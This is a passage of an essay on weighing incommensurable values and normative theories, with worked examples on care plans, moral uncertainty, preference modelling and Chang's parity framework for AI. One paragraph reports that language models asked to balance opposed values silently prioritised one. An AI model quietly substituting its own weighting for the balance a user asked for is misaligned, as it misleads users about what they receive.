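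This calculation fits all three readings. Where the weightings disagree, Raz can call the plans incomparable and Chang can call them on a par. Broome can treat each weighting as one way of making "better" precise, so that either one plan is better or the two are equally good, but it is indefinite which of these holds. He can also say that the stairlift brings staying at home closer to being the better plan, because the share of the range that favours it rises from 44 to 74 percent.

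The coordinates show whether one plan is better on both values, at what weighting the result changes and how large an improvement would have to be. They don't supply the weights or the range of admissible weights. The effect of equal weights depends on the scales, so they aren't a neutral default. If the builder had scored autonomy out of five, the plans would be at (4, 3) and (2, 8). Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then favour the care home by 4.4 to 3.6, although the plans hadn't changed.

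A space that keeps only directions, as HiVES does, loses even more information. A plan at (4, 1.5) is half as good as A on both values, but it has the same direction, so the two plans would map to the same point.

### Choosing without a best option

Whether the family can justify a choice depends on what a justification requires. If they must choose a plan that is at least as good as every alternative, neither plan qualifies. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, maximisation, which requires only that no alternative is better, so either plan qualifies. Chang requires some positive comparison, but she counts parity as one, so she can also allow either plan if the plans are on a par.

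The weaker standard permits some bad sequences of choices. The family could start with the stairlift plan at (8.5, 3), switch to the care home, and then switch back to staying at home without the stairlift, at (8, 3). Neither switch is to a worse plan, but the family ends up with a worse plan than it started with. Broome argues that people who reverse a choice must disown the earlier one, because they can't endorse both at once. Chang argues that people who commit to an option give themselves a new reason to stick to it. A program that handles every request separately can't disown an earlier choice or stay committed to it, unless its designers make it take earlier choices into account.

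The family might also find a better plan. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models agents who refine their values and so discover differences between actions they had treated as the same. Under the model's assumptions, refinement has a positive probability of revealing an action that is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A live-in carer might put the woman at (8, 8), and nobody would need to weight the values to prefer that to both original plans. But a positive probability can be very small, and the family may not be able to afford a carer.

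### Comparing whole theories

Someone who is unsure which ethical theory is right has a similar problem. One common proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness:

EC(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ CWᵢ(x)

Here pᵢ is the person's credence, or degree of belief, in theory i, and CWᵢ(x) is how strong the reasons for option x are according to that theory. The sum makes sense only if the theories' ratings share a unit.

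MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show how hard it is to find an exchange rate between two theories' units of value, even when both theories count welfare. Unlike a utilitarian, a prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Suppose the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its welfare. Raising someone's welfare from 0 to 36 is worth 36 utilitarian units and 6 prioritarian ones, a rate of 6 to 1. Raising it from 64 to 100 is also worth 36 utilitarian units but only 2 prioritarian ones, a rate of 18 to 1, so no single rate fits both cases.

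When theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues want to give equally probable ones "equal say". Ted Lockhart had suggested rescaling each theory's ratings so that all theories have the same maximum and minimum. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved, and has 1 percent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If Lockhart's rule covers every choice she might face, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Her 1 percent credence would then require her to tell the truth. They prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's ratings from their mean, by dividing each theory's ratings by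 their standard deviation.

The two rules can give different answers for the same choice. In the earlier example, a man's friend is hiding from a pursuer. Here the man may also stay silent, which Kant's version of the case excluded. He has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a strict Kantian one. The ratings of his five options are invented.

| Option | Utilitarian | Kantian | Average, scaled by range | Average, scaled by standard deviation |
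|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: a lie that sends the pursuer away | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.26 |
| b: silence, which might delay him | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 | 1.08 |
| c: the truth | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.02 |
| d: a lie he won't believe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e: a lie that leads him to the friend by accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both theories' ratings already run from 0 to 1, so scaling by range changes nothing, and silence comes out best. The standard deviation is 0.395 for the utilitarian ratings and 0.490 for the Kantian ones. Dividing each theory's ratings by its standard deviation therefore enlarges the utilitarian ratings more, so the successful lie comes out best. The full method also subtracts each theory's mean, but that changes every option's total by the same amount. Both calculations use the same beliefs of the man's about ethics and about the pursuer.

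Deleting the two useless lies, which neither theory recommends, changes the result again. The standard deviations become 0.460 and 0.471, and silence now beats the successful lie under both rules, by 1.115 to 1.087 under the second. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects scaling within a single choice, partly because such scaling can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. It favours scaling across all the choices a person might face, which is an improvement but requires someone to assign each of those choices a probability.

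The same paper speculates that its methods could help combine incommensurable goods. Applied to a single choice, they would not help the woman's family. With two plans and two values, each plan gets the top score on one value and the bottom score on the other, so equal weights always produce a tie. The plans would still tie if the care home scored 7.9 for autonomy instead of 4.

The Kantian column also depends on the assumption that the theory assigns numbers to acts. A strict Kantian may only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, with no view about how far apart they are. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence*, discusses three ways to combine theories that differ in structure. One is structural enrichment, which adds the missing structure to the simpler theory, as the table did by writing 1 and 0. Another is structural depletion, which removes any structure from the richer theories that the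 others lack.

An example from *Moral Uncertainty* shows how depletion can lose relevant information. One theory rates three options at 10, 9 and 0, and another rates them at 0, 90 and 100. The middle option is nearly the best on both, but if we keep only the rankings and give two points for first place and one for second, all three tie. The remaining approach, multi-stage aggregation, combines theories in stages, for instance starting with those that have the same structure. Tarsney finds notable drawbacks in every approach and tentatively defends this one as the least bad.

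All these methods are for one person who is unsure which ethical theory is right. A convinced Kantian and a convinced utilitarian don't share a set of credences, and neither has a reason to give half the weight to a theory they reject. Andrew Sepielli points out that we owe fairness to people, and that one can't be unfair to a theory.

### Weights inferred from behaviour

Many machines already make such trade-offs, and Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, tries to infer the weights from what they do. A self-driving car that is unsure what is in the road can brake needlessly for a plastic bag or fail to brake for a pedestrian. It brakes when its estimate of the danger passes a threshold. If its designers chose the threshold that minimises the average loss, then

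L_FP / L_FN = (dTPR / dFPR) × (P_P / P_N)

L_FP is the loss from a needless stop (a false positive), and L_FN is the loss from hitting a pedestrian (a false negative). P_P is the share of obstacles that are pedestrians, and P_N is the share that are not. TPR is the share of pedestrians for which the car brakes, and FPR is the share of harmless objects for which it brakes. The derivative dTPR / dFPR is the ratio of the rise in TPR to the rise in FPR when the car becomes slightly more cautious.

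Suppose 1 percent of obstacles are pedestrians, and a slightly more cautious car would brake for another 1 percent of the harmless objects and another 0.2 percent of the pedestrians. The ratio of losses is 0.2 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.002, so the threshold implies that hitting a pedestrian is about 500 times as bad as a needless stop. Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated agents and reconstructed the ratios used to design them.

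This is a useful way to expose a designer's trade-off. It doesn't show that the values have a common unit, because Bontempi assumes from the start that the agent minimises a weighted sum. Any threshold where the two rates are changing will yield a ratio, even a threshold that an engineer copied from a regulation. Bontempi also applies the assumption to users, and claims that a driver in Naples who accepts a car trained on quiet desert roads in Arizona puts a lower weight on human life than its designers intended, but the driver may not know where the car was trained.

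Sometimes no single set of weights fits all of a family's choices. If the family prefers staying at home to the care home, w must be above 0.556. If they later prefer the care home to staying at home with a stairlift, w must be below 0.526. A program that fits one set of weights has to treat at least one choice as a mistake or assume that the family's values have changed. By Sen's standard, both choices could be justified.

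Developers often train language models on similar data, asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this generally forces people to state a preference when they might want to say that the options are incomparable. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) questions the practice because one person's judgments may come from several values that conflict. Developers often fit such data with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score u:

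P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

If choices between A and B split evenly, the model gives both the same score, as though they were equally good. If people choose the stairlift plan over A 95 percent of the time, the model must predict that they will also choose it over B 95 percent of the time. If the small-improvement argument is right, the real split between the stairlift plan and B could stay close to even. Researchers could test this, but they would need repeated answers from the same people, because a group can split evenly even when every member has exact weights. For example, if half the members weight autonomy at 0.5 and half at 0.6, the group's choices between A and B would split evenly with or without the stairlift.

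### Scores from −10 to 10

VALUEFLOW includes a database of texts scored by how strongly they support a value. To produce the scores, Kim and colleagues mostly had language models compare two texts at a time and pick the one that supported the value more. They then used a generalisation of the Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into a score for each text, and rescaled the scores to run from −10 to 10. These scores are more stable than ratings requested directly from a model. Direct ratings from different models conflicted on whether a text supported or opposed a value 48 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the ranking method.

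Kim and colleagues fit the scores separately for each value and warn that they don't form a single scale across values. A 6 for security means that a text ranks high among texts scored for security, and a 6 for hedonism is likewise relative to texts scored for hedonism. Anyone who adds the two scores has chosen to count a point of security as equal to a point of hedonism. That choice would be much like Lockhart's rule, since the scales for both values have the same top and bottom.

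Kim and colleagues use distances as weights in one place, to build a profile of a group's values from its survey answers. They score each answer for every value and weight the score by how close the answer is to that value in HiVES. With these profiles, three language models predicted the groups' most likely answers 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points more accurately than when the prompt only named the group. This supports using the weights for prediction, but not for deciding whether the woman should move, because a text can be close to "wellbeing" without showing that wellbeing matters more than autonomy.

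In another experiment, models had to express several values at once, each at a level from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). Similar values combined roughly as requested, but when values were opposed, the models tended to prioritise one. When models were told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one score fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly. With five values at different levels, the one set at +2 mostly determined the result. Requesting strong universalism and mild conformity could lower the conformity score.

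The unequal falls are hard to interpret because a change of −2 on one value may not be as large as −2 on another. But if a value's score rises when the prompt asks the model to reject that value, that is a failure whatever the scale. Giving one value priority may be reasonable when a single answer can't express both, but neither the user nor the researchers chose which one, so a user who asked for a balance would get the model's own weighting without being told.

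### A machine that can answer "hard choice"

Chang wants machines to identify cases where options are on a par and hand those cases to people. Forcing a ranking on such options distorts values, according to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper. Under the Parity Framework proposed in Chang's draft, a system can recommend either option, call them equal or report a hard choice. One possible version gives each criterion a range of weights instead of a single weight. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project to develop the idea.

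In the draft's main example, a hiring system finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative colleague. If the hiring committee commits to productivity, the system makes the smallest change that puts the productive candidate ahead. If the committee just picks someone without committing to either value, the system records the choice but keeps treating such pairs as hard. Chang insists that the committee must actually commit, and that correctly predicting its decision isn't enough, because in her view committing creates a reason that didn't exist before.

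If the weight on autonomy can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, the system would label the choice between the two care plans "hard". If the family committed to autonomy, the smallest change to the interval that reflects this would raise its lower end to just above 0.556, and the system would then recommend staying at home. The change would also affect other choices. Plans at (8, 3) and (4, 7.5) score equally at a weight of 0.53, so they were a hard choice under the old interval, but the system would now recommend the first without asking. That is right if the same family is choosing again, but wrong if a care agency uses the system for all its clients, because one family's commitment would then determine what it recommends to the others.

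This proposal accommodates incommensurability better than Ethics2vec does, because it doesn't assume that exact weights exist. But someone still has to set the ends of the interval, and an engineer who set them at 0.57 and 0.6 would have made the woman's case easy before her family saw it. Chang criticises designs that leave weights to the engineer, and prefers to start from judgments about particular cases.

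In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurability. Part of the difficulty is that a program can detect that neither plan is better on both values, but the same is true of (8, 3) and (7.9, 8), which few people would find a hard choice. Wang adds that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. A car that has to brake within a second can't wait for its passengers to commit to an option. Chang accepts that her approach would be too slow for some uses and thinks AI is less suitable for areas full of hard choices.

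### Debating the weights

People make these choices too, usually without a common unit. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system facing incommensurable values must rely on implicit weights, break ties arbitrarily or defer to human judgment every time, and that none of these is satisfactory. But the woman's family has no better method, and few people would say the family must not choose. If AI systems are to help with such decisions, it seems unreasonable to require a solution that no person has.

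Explicit weights also have an advantage over intuition because people can argue about them. If a care agency published weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its clients could object that it undervalued wellbeing. They could not easily object if the same weights were hidden in a threshold or in a model's bias towards one value. However, readers may mistake a published 0.6 for a measurement. The agency could avoid this by reporting where the result changes. For these scores, it would tell the family that staying at home is the better plan if autonomy gets more than 56 percent of the weight.

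A strict Kantian can't join that debate, because no finite weight for truthfulness can capture an absolute ban on lying. Raz would also refuse, for a different reason, to put a price on companionship. The woman's family may have no such objection and could ask her what she wants, but if they let her answer decide, they have already put her autonomy first.
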